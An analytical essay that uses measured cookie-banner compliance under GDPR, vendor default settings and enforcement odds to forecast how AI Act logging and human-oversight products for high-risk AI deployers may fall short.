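# What Cookie Consent Platforms Predict About AI Oversight and Logging Products

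## Two markets created by legal duties

A consent platform is software that a website owner buys to ask visitors for permission to track them, record the answer and pass it on. Most people know only its visible part, the consent banner with buttons such as "Accept all". Researchers and the industry call the software a consent management platform, or CMP, and the website owner a publisher. Consent platforms exist because European law forbids most online tracking unless the visitor agrees.

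An oversight product is software that helps an organisation supervise, log or document its AI systems. The market for these products is younger, and part of its demand comes from the EU's AI Act, whose logging and human oversight duties begin to apply on 2 December 2027. In both markets, the buyer carries most of the legal duty and the seller offers a ready-made way to meet it. Researchers have been able to measure how well purchased banners meet the law since 2018. Nobody can yet do the same for AI oversight products, so the older market is a basis for forecasting the newer one. How good a basis it is depends first on what the products do and what the two bodies of law require.

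### From page load to stored choice

Suppose someone in Lyon opens a newspaper's website for the first time. The newspaper has placed a script from its consent platform ahead of the scripts for advertising and audience measurement, so the browser runs it first. The script checks for a record of an earlier choice. It usually infers the visitor's country from the IP address too, because the newspaper may want a different banner, or none, outside Europe. It finds no record, so it displays the banner.

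Meanwhile, the website owner has to keep the tracking scripts from running. One way is to mark each script in the page's code so that the browser skips it until the consent platform releases it. Another is to load the scripts through a tag manager, which starts them only under conditions the owner has set. Some consent platforms also scan the site, match the trackers they find against a database and sort them into categories such as "strictly necessary", "statistics" and "marketing". A script that the scan missed, or that a marketing team later added without marking it, runs regardless of what the visitor chooses.

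The visitor then accepts all tracking, uses the reject option (a button that refuses all non-essential tracking) if the owner provides one, or opens a settings screen and chooses by category. The platform stores the choice in the browser, as a cookie or in a similar store, typically with the time and a reference to the banner version. Many platforms also send a copy to their own servers so the website owner can later prove that the visitor consented. The platform then releases the scripts in the permitted categories. On later visits, it finds the record and keeps the banner hidden until the record expires, the visitor clears the browser, or the owner changes the list of trackers enough to need a new answer.

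Blocking scripts controls only what runs in the visitor's browser, but a single advertising slot can involve dozens of companies whose code never appears on the page. An advertising script sends a description of the slot and the visitor to an exchange, which forwards it to possible bidders. Each bidder needs to know whether the visitor consented. IAB Europe, the trade association of the online advertising industry, launched the Transparency and Consent Framework in April 2018 to give all these companies one format for communicating the visitor's choice.

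The framework rests on a shared list of vendors, which here means advertising companies. Each vendor has a number and declares the purposes for which it wants data, chosen from a standard list. Version 2.2, from 2023, lists eleven purposes. The first is storing or reading information on a device, and later ones include building an advertising profile. A consent platform must register with IAB Europe to take part. It shows the visitor the purposes and vendors and encodes the answers in the "TC string", a line of characters that decodes into a row of bits. The first bits identify the consent platform, the dates and the version of the vendor list. Later bits record consent, with in effect one bit per purpose and one per vendor, set to 1 for consent and 0 for none. A second set of bits covers vendors that rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that needs no consent but gives people a right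 to object. Version 2.2 stopped vendors from using legitimate interest for personalised advertising and personalised content.

Scripts on the page get the string by calling a standard function, and companies further along the chain receive it inside the bid request. A bidder with the number 200 looks up bit 200 and the bits for the purposes it has declared, and the framework's rules require it to act on what it finds. But recipients can still ignore the string, and nobody can tell from the string alone that a consent platform encoded the wrong answer. The EU's Court of Justice held in March 2024 that the string is personal data when someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address. Google runs a separate signal, Consent Mode, for its own advertising and analytics tags, and many websites send both.

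### Why the rush came in 2018

Article 5(3) of the 2002 ePrivacy Directive makes cookie banners necessary. It covers cookies and any other means of storing information on a person's device or reading information already there. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice confirmed that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal data. Website owners must give users clear and comprehensive information and then get their consent. Consent is not required if the sole purpose of the storage or access is to transmit a communication, or if it is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. The second exception covers a cookie that remembers the contents of a shopping basket, but neither exception covers advertising cookies.

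The first version of the article required websites only to inform users about cookies and give them a chance to refuse. Legislators replaced this with a consent requirement in 2009, and member states had until May 2011 to put it into national law. The large change to the cookie rule therefore came years before the rush to buy consent platforms. It had little effect on most websites because the directive used the definition of consent from the 1995 Data Protection Directive. That definition required a freely given, specific and informed indication of a person's wishes, but left room for argument about what counted as an indication. The British regulator's 2012 guidance accepted implied consent. Websites usually responded with a banner saying that continued browsing meant agreement, with an "OK" button beside it, which a free script could produce.

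The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the 1995 directive on 25 May 2018, and the ePrivacy Directive, which had borrowed the older law's definition of consent, has used the GDPR's since then. Under Article 4(11), consent must also be unambiguous and given by a statement or "a clear affirmative action". A recital (part of the explanatory preamble) rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. Under Article 7, whoever relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that the person gave it, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

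The wording of Article 5(3) had not changed, but a banner with an "OK" button was no longer enough. Website owners now needed software that blocked tracking until the visitor acted, separated one purpose from another, kept proof of consent and let people change their minds. That is a lot for a local newspaper or shop to write and maintain. The GDPR's fines, of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for data processing that follows an invalid consent, made doing nothing look riskier. Advertising companies also wanted a consent signal they could read before they would bid.

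Timing also mattered. The GDPR was adopted in 2016, but the advertising industry released its framework only a month before the regulation began to apply. Regulators had issued guidelines on what consent meant but no technical specification for a banner, so vendors and a trade association decided most of the practical details, such as what the first screen would contain, what the record would hold, and who would receive it.

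### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems. The high-risk examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs for recruitment, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and the scoring of exams. Annex III of the act lists uses like these. A second group is AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as robot-assisted surgery.

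Legislators amended the act in July 2026. The official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes changes to Articles 11, 17, 25 and 27, but none to Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, the four that matter most for oversight products. The duties in those four articles will apply later than planned. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has the consolidated text.

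Article 12 requires that a high-risk AI system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its whole lifetime, producing an event log of what the system did and when. The log must capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. For most systems, the article doesn't specify which fields the log must contain. It sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

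That last item has no explicit counterpart elsewhere. If a recruiter overrides a CV-ranking system, or accepts its ranking with little scrutiny, Article 12 does not expressly require the log to name the recruiter. One could argue that such an event is relevant to monitoring the system in use, but a provider could argue that it isn't, and a product built on either reading would have some support in the text.

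Article 14 deals with human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. They can build the oversight measures into the system, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people in charge must be in a position to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
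- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produced
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the whole list. The rule is again firmer for remote biometric identification: the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some policing, migration, border and asylum uses. A firm can check in a minute that a stop button exists, but it is much harder to establish whether a reviewer is still aware of automation bias on the two-hundredth application of the day, and the article gives no measure for this.

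Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. This duty may fall mostly on whichever of the two runs the system on its own machines. Under Article 21, an authority can demand access to the provider's logs by a reasoned request, but again only to those under the provider's control. By contrast, Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years. A job applicant who complains after eight months might therefore find that the description of the system still exists but the record of how it treated the application has been lawfully deleted.

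The remaining deployer duties are in Article 26. A deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions. Under Article 13, those instructions must describe, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. The deployer must also monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the authority and the provider or distributor. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them.

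Like the GDPR, these duties require a person to make a real decision and an organisation to keep a record. But consent banners are for someone outside the organisation who has an interest in the answer, while Article 14 is about an employee or contractor whose employer may well prefer a quick approval.

### New dates, and standards that are not ready

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release. The Council followed on 29 June. The regulation, dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July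 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old Annex III deadline.

Not every system will have to comply on the new dates, because a grace period covers systems already on the market. The 2026 regulation's preamble interprets this period broadly. Once a provider has lawfully placed one unit of a type and model on the market before the date, it can keep selling further units without new obligations as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant design change ends the exemption. A sample of high-risk systems in early 2028 will therefore include some that lawfully lack proper logs. The requirements for AI in regulated products are also uncertain, because the Commission must adopt measures by 2 August 2027 specifying where equivalent sector rules can limit the act's requirements, and the logging and oversight articles are among those it may limit.

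The regulation's preamble gives two reasons for the delay: member states were slow to set up their authorities, and the technical standards were late. The late standards directly affect oversight products. A harmonised standard is a voluntary European technical standard, and those who follow it are presumed to comply once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the Official Journal. It is the nearest thing to a specification that a vendor can build to and a buyer can check. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for which it has requested standards, with logging and human oversight as separate items. The Commission sent the request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, records that the two bodies missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August.

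One standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems for AI providers, has been completed. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The standard covers how a provider organises its work. It will help a firm show that it has procedures, but it does not specify what a log entry should contain or what a reviewer should see on the screen.

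The logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was still a draft in October. It reached public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote, on 28 May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists 12 February 2025 as the due date for that step. The ballot runs for twelve weeks, according to ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026), the Serbian standards institute's record of the same draft. An international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had become a final draft and that both documents were meant to serve Article 12. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* summarises the international text as offering common requirements and an information model for logging events.

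Human oversight, the article that is hardest to turn into a checklist, is further behind, and its standard started last. It now shares a separate draft, prEN 18229-3, with transparency. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026) lists that draft as a newly approved project on 11 March 2026. As of 21 October, European Parliament Research still counted every AI Act standard except the one on quality management as under development.

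The standards bodies have tried to speed up their work. Under an exceptional measure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), an AI standard can skip the final formal vote if the enquiry goes well, and the drafters deal with the enquiry comments in the next edition. This saves months, but a first edition could be published with known objections unanswered, and vendors would build their products to it. The drafting has also drawn criticism for being too closed. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission for more openness in the organisations that write the standards.

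For now, a vendor that advertises logging or oversight "for the AI Act" can point only to the Act's articles and to drafts. Sellers of consent platforms were in a similar position in the spring of 2018, when they had to turn general legal wording into screens and records. But the AI industry has an official specification on its way, which the cookie industry never had. If the logging standard arrives well before December 2027, firms that bought early may have to change what they bought.

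### Four kinds of oversight product

The label covers products that do quite different jobs. An employer that uses an AI system to rank job applications could buy any of these:

- Governance platforms keep an inventory of an organisation's AI systems along with their risk categories, documents and open tasks. A compliance officer enters the CV-ranking system, answers a questionnaire, sees it classed as high-risk and receives a list of documents to complete. The platform may never connect to the system it describes.
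- Logging and tracing tools record what a system does as it runs. For each application the tool stores the time, the version of the model, a reference to the CV and the resulting score. Where an AI agent carries out a task in many steps, tracing links the steps so that someone can follow them in order afterwards. These tools answer most directly to Articles 12, 19 and 26(6).
- Review and approval tools hold an output until a person has decided on it. The system proposes to reject a candidate, a recruiter sees the proposal with some supporting information, and then clicks to approve or override. This is how a vendor would usually package Article 14, and it is the closest relative of the consent banner, with a screen, a click and a stored result.
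- Controls on staff use of AI watch or restrict what employees do with AI services, often through the browser or the company network. When a recruiter pastes a stack of CVs into a public chatbot, the control shows a warning or blocks the paste.

Vendors often bundle several of these, so the boundaries are rough. The link to the law also varies. None of the four articles requires a company to monitor its employees' chatbot use, and firms already had reasons to do so before the AI Act, chiefly confidentiality and data protection. Article 25 creates an indirect link, because a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider, with all of a provider's duties. If the recruiter's chatbot ranking became the firm's regular practice, the firm could become a provider without having bought a high-risk system.

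The sellers of these products have few duties of their own under the act. One is in Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply tools or components for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. Because the paragraph concerns the provider's suppliers, a vendor that sells a stand-alone governance platform to a deployer would seem to fall outside it. The employer in the example would then be responsible for its oversight under Article 26, much as a website owner is responsible for a banner that someone else designed.

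## How often consent banners met the law

A website shows its consent banner to every new visitor, so researchers can check it without anyone's cooperation. They mostly use crawlers, programs that open thousands of websites in turn and record what appears on the screen. Their published pass rates for the years since 2018 range from about 3% to about 45%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted as passing.

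### The test for minimal compliance

Researchers check banners with a crawler, which can find a button labelled "Reject all" but can't judge whether a paragraph about profiling is clear enough for the visitor's consent to be informed. They therefore test a few requirements that have a yes-or-no answer, and call a banner minimally compliant if it meets all of them. Such a banner may still break the law in ways the crawler did not check, so the rate of minimal compliance is an upper limit on the rate of full compliance.

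In September 2019, sixteen months after the GDPR began to apply, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues crawled the UK's 10,000 most visited websites for *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020). The crawler could read banners from five common consent platforms (Cookiebot, Crownpeak, OneTrust, QuantCast and TrustArc) and collected usable data from 680 sites. A banner passed if consent required a clear action such as a click, refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and no box for an optional purpose or vendor was pre-ticked on any screen. Of the 680 sites, 80 (11.8%) passed.

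Almost a third of the sites treated actions such as scrolling or moving to another page as consent, and 16.8% of all sites treated the visit itself as consent. More than half (56.2%) had pre-ticked boxes. Sites most often failed the requirement on refusing: only 12.6% made refusing as easy as accepting, and half had no button for refusing everything on any screen. The crawler counted clicks and ignored colour and size, so a site with a bright "Accept" button beside a pale grey "Reject" could pass.

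Five years later, a team with the same lead author ran a much larger crawl. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) covered 31 countries, with up to 10,000 popular sites under each country's own domain, such as .fr or .pl. The crawl ran from 12 August to 4 September 2024, collected data from 254,148 sites and found banners on 169,901 of them. Of those banners, 25,789 (15%) were minimally compliant. The share ranged from 28% in Spain to 3% in Slovenia.

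The definition had changed since 2019. This time, the crawler looked only at the banner's first screen, which had to meet three conditions:

- it offered both an accept and a reject option, and the two were about equally prominent
- it had no pre-ticked boxes for optional purposes
- it let the visitor choose by purpose or vendor, or had a settings button.

To compare prominence, the researchers scored each button mainly on its colour saturation and its contrast with the background. They treated two buttons as equally prominent if their scores differed by less than 0.5, a cut-off they chose because the differences clustered on either side of it. They tested only the first screen because regulators expect both options there and people rarely go further. In an experiment in the 2020 study, participants opened a second screen only 6.9% of the time.

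The rules favoured the website in doubtful cases. A button reading "Accept only necessary cookies" counted as a reject option, and a settings button counted as offering detailed choices even though the crawler never opened it.

The rise from 11.8% to 15% over five years understates how much banners improved, because the later test was stricter about the reject option, where most banners fail. In 2019, only 12.6% of sites let users refuse in as few clicks as it took to accept. In 2024, about 45% of banners had a reject option on the first screen, but many of them failed on prominence, which the earlier crawler had not measured.

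### Reject options rose and pre-ticked boxes fell

A series that applies one test throughout shows the trend better. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) built one from web archives, covering 11,364 sites in 30 countries at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. The researchers used pages saved by HTTPArchive, a project that visits millions of pages every month and saves the files they load. They replayed these pages in a browser, filling gaps from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, and ran a banner detector on the result.

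The detector found a banner on 2,479 sites throughout the period. Of these, 73 (2.94%) offered both an accept and a reject option in September 2018, and 760 (30.66%) did in September 2024. Offering both was the only requirement, and the reject option could be on any screen. Because the sites stayed the same, the increase can't come from a change in the sample. But the series leaves out sites that added a banner later, and by 2024 the detector was finding banners on 4,060 sites.

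Other studies found the same trend. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared earlier results with a new hand-labelled sample. In a 2018 sample of EU sites, 3.2% of banners had accept and reject options on the first screen, compared with 60.6% in the paper's own sample from December 2024. Among 389 German websites that one of the earlier studies checked twice, about a year apart, the share rose from 15.3% in 2021 to 47.8% in 2022.

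Pre-ticked boxes, by contrast, became less common. Two studies of 2019 banners found them on 46.5% and 56.2% of sites. A study from 2022 found them on 1.9%, and Grossman and colleagues found them on 1.3% of EU sites. The fall is real, but these numbers probably exaggerate it. The 56.2% includes boxes on every screen of the banner, while the recent figures cover only boxes on the first. In the 2025 study by Nouwens and colleagues, 3% of all banners had a pre-ticked box on the first screen, but only 16% had any boxes there, and 17% of those had at least one pre-ticked. Nouwens and colleagues did not check the boxes behind the settings button.

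In 2024, 9% of consent banners gave visitors no options and only told them that the site used cookies, a practice the GDPR was supposed to end.

### Why figures from the same months disagree

Three of these studies measured reject options in the second half of 2024, with results of 31%, 45% and 61%. Dimova and colleagues had the lowest figure, even though they accepted a reject option on any screen and the other two teams required it on the first.

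Part of the gap comes from the archives. A consent platform's script often calls another script, which calls a third, and if the archive failed to save one of them, the banner doesn't appear in the replay. Dimova and colleagues checked 500 sites by hand and found that their method had captured only 53.2% of the banners they could find. They argue that the missing banners are spread across many consent platforms, so the trend should hold.

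The trend probably holds, but the archive's figures look too low. They are below the live figures from Nouwens and colleagues in all 23 countries for which both exist, including Denmark (61% against 72%), France (42% against 63%) and Poland (20% against 29%). The banner detector is unlikely to be the main reason. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier, less extensive version of it on live websites for *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, using a March 2023 list of popular sites. They found a reject option on 43% of banners that had an accept button, more than the archive showed a year and a half later.

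HTTPArchive also visits sites from the United States, and some European sites treat American visitors differently. Grossman and colleagues loaded 1,003 EU sites from both Paris and New York and found that 115 showed a banner only to the visitor in Paris. Of those 115 banners, 56% fully complied by the study's standard, compared with 45% of all banners EU sites showed to EU visitors. An archive that records the American view would therefore miss banners that were somewhat more compliant than average. Choosing long-running banners may lower the figure further, since a site that installed one in 2018 may never have replaced it.

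The choice of sites also affects the results of live crawls. The 2025 study took up to 10,000 sites per country, so Slovenia, where 20% of banners had a reject option, counted about as much as Germany, where 54% did. Grossman and colleagues drew their EU sites from a worldwide popularity ranking, half from the top and half at random, which presumably gave large countries more weight. Their sample was also small, with banners on roughly 690 EU sites.

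Selecting sites by consent platform causes a different distortion. Bouhoula and colleagues showed this by running their own crawler on the kinds of sites that earlier teams had chosen. On sites using the five platforms from the 2020 study, 60.2% of banners blocked the page until the visitor responded, compared with 46.5% across all sites with a banner. A sample limited to those platforms can miss the banners that site owners built themselves.

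| Study | Banners examined | What a banner needed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues, 2020 | 680 UK sites using one of five platforms, September 2019 | Active consent; refusing takes no more clicks than accepting; no pre-ticked boxes on any screen | 11.8% |
| Nouwens and colleagues, 2025 | 169,901 banners in 31 countries, August–September 2024 | On the first screen: equally prominent accept and reject options; no pre-ticked boxes; detailed choices or a settings button | 15% |
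| Dimova and colleagues, 2026 | 2,479 archived sites with a banner since 2018, September 2024 | Accept and reject options on any screen | 30.7% |
| Bouhoula and colleagues, 2024 | 33,431 banners with an accept button, 2023 | A reject option on any screen the crawler reached | 43.3% |
| Grossman and colleagues, 2025 | About 690 banners on EU sites, December 2024 | Accept and reject options on the first screen; detailed choices there or behind a button | 44.9% |

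Most of the difference between the 45% in the last row and the 15% disappears if banners with a more prominent accept button count as non-compliant. Grossman and colleagues recorded prominence separately and found that the accept button drew more attention on 38% of the compliant banners in their full sample. If the same share applied to the EU sites, removing those banners would lower the 45% to about 28%. Differences in the samples and in how each team measured prominence could account for much of the rest.

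### Requirements outside the test

Even the strictest of these tests leaves out many legal requirements. Nouwens and colleagues say their 2025 crawl did not cover the banner's second screen, visitors' ability to withdraw consent later, tracking that starts before the visitor answers, or the quality of the information given to visitors.

A more elaborate crawler, built by Bouhoula and colleagues, can detect some of this by clicking through the banner and comparing its text with the cookies the site sets. On 26.1% of sites with a banner, it found advertising or analytics cookies even though the banner's first screen did not mention that purpose. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) reports a crawl of 14,000 sites in the EU, the US and the global top ranks. It found that sites frequently made it hard to withdraw consent and often set cookies before the visitor had consented, neither of which the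 tests in the table would detect.

Other duties, such as being able to prove consent, leave little trace in the browser. A crawler may detect the browser sending a record to the consent platform's server, but not whether the site's owner could find that record two years later or whether it matches the screen the visitor saw.

Adding any of these requirements to the test could only lower the pass rate. Bouhoula and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bollinger and colleagues that checked nearly 27,000 sites for eight types of violation and found that 5.3% had none. Several of the checks were for details about individual cookies that the law does not require, so 5.3% underestimates legal compliance, but it does show how low the pass rate can get when a test has many parts.

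### How separate failures combine

The pass rate falls faster with each added requirement if different banners fail each one than if the same banners fail them all. The 2025 study by Nouwens and colleagues gives enough detail to work out which happened. On the first screen, 56% of banners had no reject option, and another 24% had one that was less visible than the accept option. These groups don't overlap, so 20% passed this part of the test. Of all the banners, 70% offered detailed choices or a settings button, and 97% had nothing pre-ticked.

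Suppose these three results are independent, meaning that a banner with a fair reject option is no more likely than any other to pass the remaining two requirements. The share that passes everything is then the product of the three:

0.20 × 0.70 × 0.97 ≈ 0.14

In the crawl, 15% of banners met every requirement, close to the rate expected if the requirements were independent. The rate could not have exceeded 20%, because only 20% of banners had a fair reject option, the requirement met least often.

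Most banners failed because of the requirement on reject options. About 68% would have passed without it, but only about 14% passed with it. The other two requirements together made a much smaller difference. Most website owners met those two and failed the one most likely to reduce the number of people who accept tracking.

In 2019, the failures overlapped far more. Refusing was as easy as accepting on 12.6% of sites, and 43.8% had no pre-ticked boxes. If the requirements were independent, at most 5.5% of sites would have met them all, but 11.8% did. Nearly all the sites that met the hardest requirement, making refusal as easy as acceptance, also met the others, perhaps because 73 of the 80 sites that met them all used the same platform, QuantCast.

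### Six duties for an AI deployer

The same calculation can be run for AI oversight, with invented numbers in place of measured ones. Take an employer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applications. One could divide its logging and oversight duties under Article 26 into six:

1. keep the event logs
2. follow the provider's instructions
3. monitor the system in use
4. assign oversight to people with the right competence and training
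5. give those people the authority and support to intervene
6. suspend use and report a suspected risk.

If 80% of such employers meet each of the six duties, and meeting one doesn't change the chance of meeting another, then 26% (0.8 to the sixth power) meet all six. At 90% per duty, the share would be 53%, and at 95%, 74%. For half of these employers to comply fully, about 89% would need to meet each duty.

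The calculation assumes that every duty applies to every employer and has a yes-or-no answer. But the sixth duty, to suspend a system that gives cause for concern, applies only to employers whose systems have done so. The 80% figure is also arbitrary.

Compliance with one duty is also probably not independent of compliance with the others. An employer with a capable compliance department, or an oversight product that covers several duties properly, will tend to do well on several at once. If the same 80% of employers met every duty, the combined rate would be 80%. Overlap at least doubled the combined rate in the 2019 consent banner data but added little more than a percentage point in the 2024 data, so the banner data don't provide a fixed correction for it.

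Equal pass rates are the least realistic assumption. If 90% of employers met five of the duties but only 30% met the remaining one, 18% would meet all six. The fifth duty is the most likely to be the one with the low pass rate. A firm can buy log storage and a training course, but a reviewer with real authority to intervene needs time for each case and will sometimes overrule a result the employer would prefer to accept.

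The first audits of AI deployers will therefore probably find that the share of firms meeting every duty is close to the share meeting the most burdensome one, even if most firms meet most of the others. This forecast follows the pattern in both crawls by Nouwens and colleagues. In 2019, 12.6% of sites met the hardest requirement and 11.8% met all of them. In 2024, the figures were 20% and 15%.

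## What vendors sell and what they set by default

At least two-thirds of the banners in the 2024 crawl by Nouwens and colleagues came from a vendor rather than from the website owner's developers. The shortage of fair reject options therefore depends partly on what vendors sell and on what an owner gets by accepting every suggestion during setup.

Website owners want legal protection and a high acceptance rate from a consent platform. Termly's *Ask the Privacy Experts* recommends a platform as an alternative to "paying expensive attorney fees", and Consent Studio's *What is a Consent Management platform (CMP)?* offers one that "ensures compliance with privacy regulations". No vendor can ensure compliance alone, because it also depends on the settings the owner picks and the scripts the owner adds later. Owners want a high acceptance rate because advertisers generally pay less to reach visitors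 they can't track.

These aims conflict over the reject option, which makes the banner legally safer but lowers the acceptance rate. The consent rule exists to protect visitors, but they don't choose the platform or pay for it, and they can't switch to a competitor's. A vendor may lose customers if its banner reduces their advertising income, but it loses no sales by frustrating visitors. AI oversight products are sold the same way. An employer buys the tool that a recruiter is supposed to use to check rejections, and the rejected applicants have no say in the choice.

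### Ten services on empty websites

Toth, Bielova and Roca (2022), in *On dark patterns and manipulation of website publishers by CMPs*, studied consent platforms from the buyer's side. They built websites with no content or trackers, signed up with each vendor as a site owner would, and installed the proposed banner unchanged. If a vendor asked, they chose the GDPR version. They tested ten services from five vendors: Quantcast, Cookiebot, Crownpeak, Cookie Script and CookiePro, a self-service brand of OneTrust. Prices ranged from nothing to $1,000 a year. Most of the work took place between April and November 2021, when the French data protection authority was already enforcing a rule that refusing cookies must be as simple as accepting them.

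Several vendors advertised higher acceptance rates. Crownpeak described its product on its website as "Made for Marketers" and its competitors' products as made for compliance or privacy. CookiePro told website owners it could "maximize opt-in" and offered A/B testing, which shows two versions of a banner to different visitors and reports which one gets more consent.

The default banners mostly favoured acceptance too. In six of the ten (Quantcast's, both of Cookiebot's and all three of Cookie Script's), the accept button stood out more than the reject button. CookiePro's free service for registered users had no reject button on the first screen. Only CookiePro's other free service, which needs no account, gave the two buttons the same font, colour and size on that screen. Its second screen put "Allow All" at the top and "Reject All" at the bottom. A website owner in France who kept the default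 settings would in most cases have had a banner that broke the French rule.

On an empty website, Quantcast's default banner was set to collect consent for 751 companies, the advertising industry's entire shared vendor list on 28 May 2021. Website owners could remove companies by hand, or add Google's list of another 641 with one click. CookiePro's account-free service didn't let them change the list. These long lists weren't technically necessary, since Cookiebot, Crownpeak, Cookie Script and CookiePro's paid service listed only companies that a scan had found on the site or that the owner had added.

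Website owners seem to have left such presets alone. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) draws on the 2019 crawl of UK websites, in which banners from the five largest vendors requested consent for a median of 315 companies at once. Quantcast's banners nearly always requested it for 542, and hundreds of owners deciding separately would hardly have chosen the same number.

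A visitor who clicked "Disagree" in Quantcast's banner refused only the data processing that needed consent. Some advertisers rely on legitimate interest instead, and to stop their processing, the visitor had to open "More options", find the legitimate interest settings and object to the companies there.

Four of the five vendors also offered a tracker scanner. CookiePro's rated the empty website "High Risk" because it had no banner and no privacy notice, though a site without trackers needs no banner. Cookie Script's showed the researchers the message "Add cookie compliance" for the same kind of site. Frequent rescanning is more useful, because when an owner adds a tracker, the banner may omit it until the next scan. Cookiebot scanned once a month by default. Daily scans cost €62 a month on top of the premium plan, and owners saw that price only after subscribing to the plan.

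Quantcast had an interest in the visitor's data because it also sells audience measurement. In January 2021, its banner set a tracking cookie before the visitor had answered. After an update on 5 March, it set the cookie only after consent. The update reached customers through a script that Quantcast hosts, so site owners didn't have to do anything. A vendor that can do this could also change a banner's buttons, for better or worse.

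Toth and colleagues told the vendors they contacted that they were doing academic research, and several did not give them access to their products. OneTrust gave them a presentation but refused access to its trial version. LiveRamp, whose contact form appeared only to visitors who accepted tracking, said its service was "only for publishers" and did not follow up. TrustArc did not reply within a month, and its terms prohibited attempts to discover the product's "underlying ideas or algorithms" without written agreement. The study therefore mostly covers products that anyone could buy online, rather than those sold through a sales team, which larger companies tend to buy.

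The experiment shows that a banner could fail on its vendor's default settings, but not how many paying customers kept those settings. The sample of ten services is also small, and vendors may have changed their defaults in the years since.

### When a weak banner pays

Some owners may prefer a banner that makes refusing harder than the law allows. For an owner who cares only about money, such a banner pays when the extra revenue exceeds the expected fine:

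R > p × F

R is the extra revenue in a year, p is the chance of a fine in that year, and F is the size of the fine. The weak banner is more profitable when p is below the break-even chance, R divided by F.

Suppose a site has 10 million visits a year and earns €5 more from a thousand visits with consent than from a thousand without. Experiments cited by Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the reject option from the first screen raised acceptance by 13 to 30 percentage points. A 20-point rise would give the site 2 million more visits with consent, worth an extra €10,000 a year. A €100,000 fine would deter the owner only if the chance of being fined exceeded 10% a year. The traffic, revenue and fine are invented.

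The real chance seems far lower. Dimova and colleagues found 287 cases that mention cookies in GDPRhub, a database of national decisions run by the privacy group noyb. The 2024 crawl found about 144,000 banners that failed the test for minimal compliance. If every case had concerned a different one of those banners, about 0.2% of their owners would have faced a case in the roughly six years since 2018. The owner in the example would have earned an extra €60,000 in that time. With a 0.2% chance of a fine, the fine would have to be about €30 million to outweigh that gain, which is above the GDPR's ceiling of €20 million for a company of that size.

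This estimate is rough. The database is incomplete, some cases had nothing to do with banners or ended without a fine, and regulators tend to pursue large companies, so a major news site runs a higher risk than a local shop. The model also leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and the risk that an authority orders the owner to change the banner. These factors would make a weak banner less attractive, but their effect would have to be large to close a gap this size.

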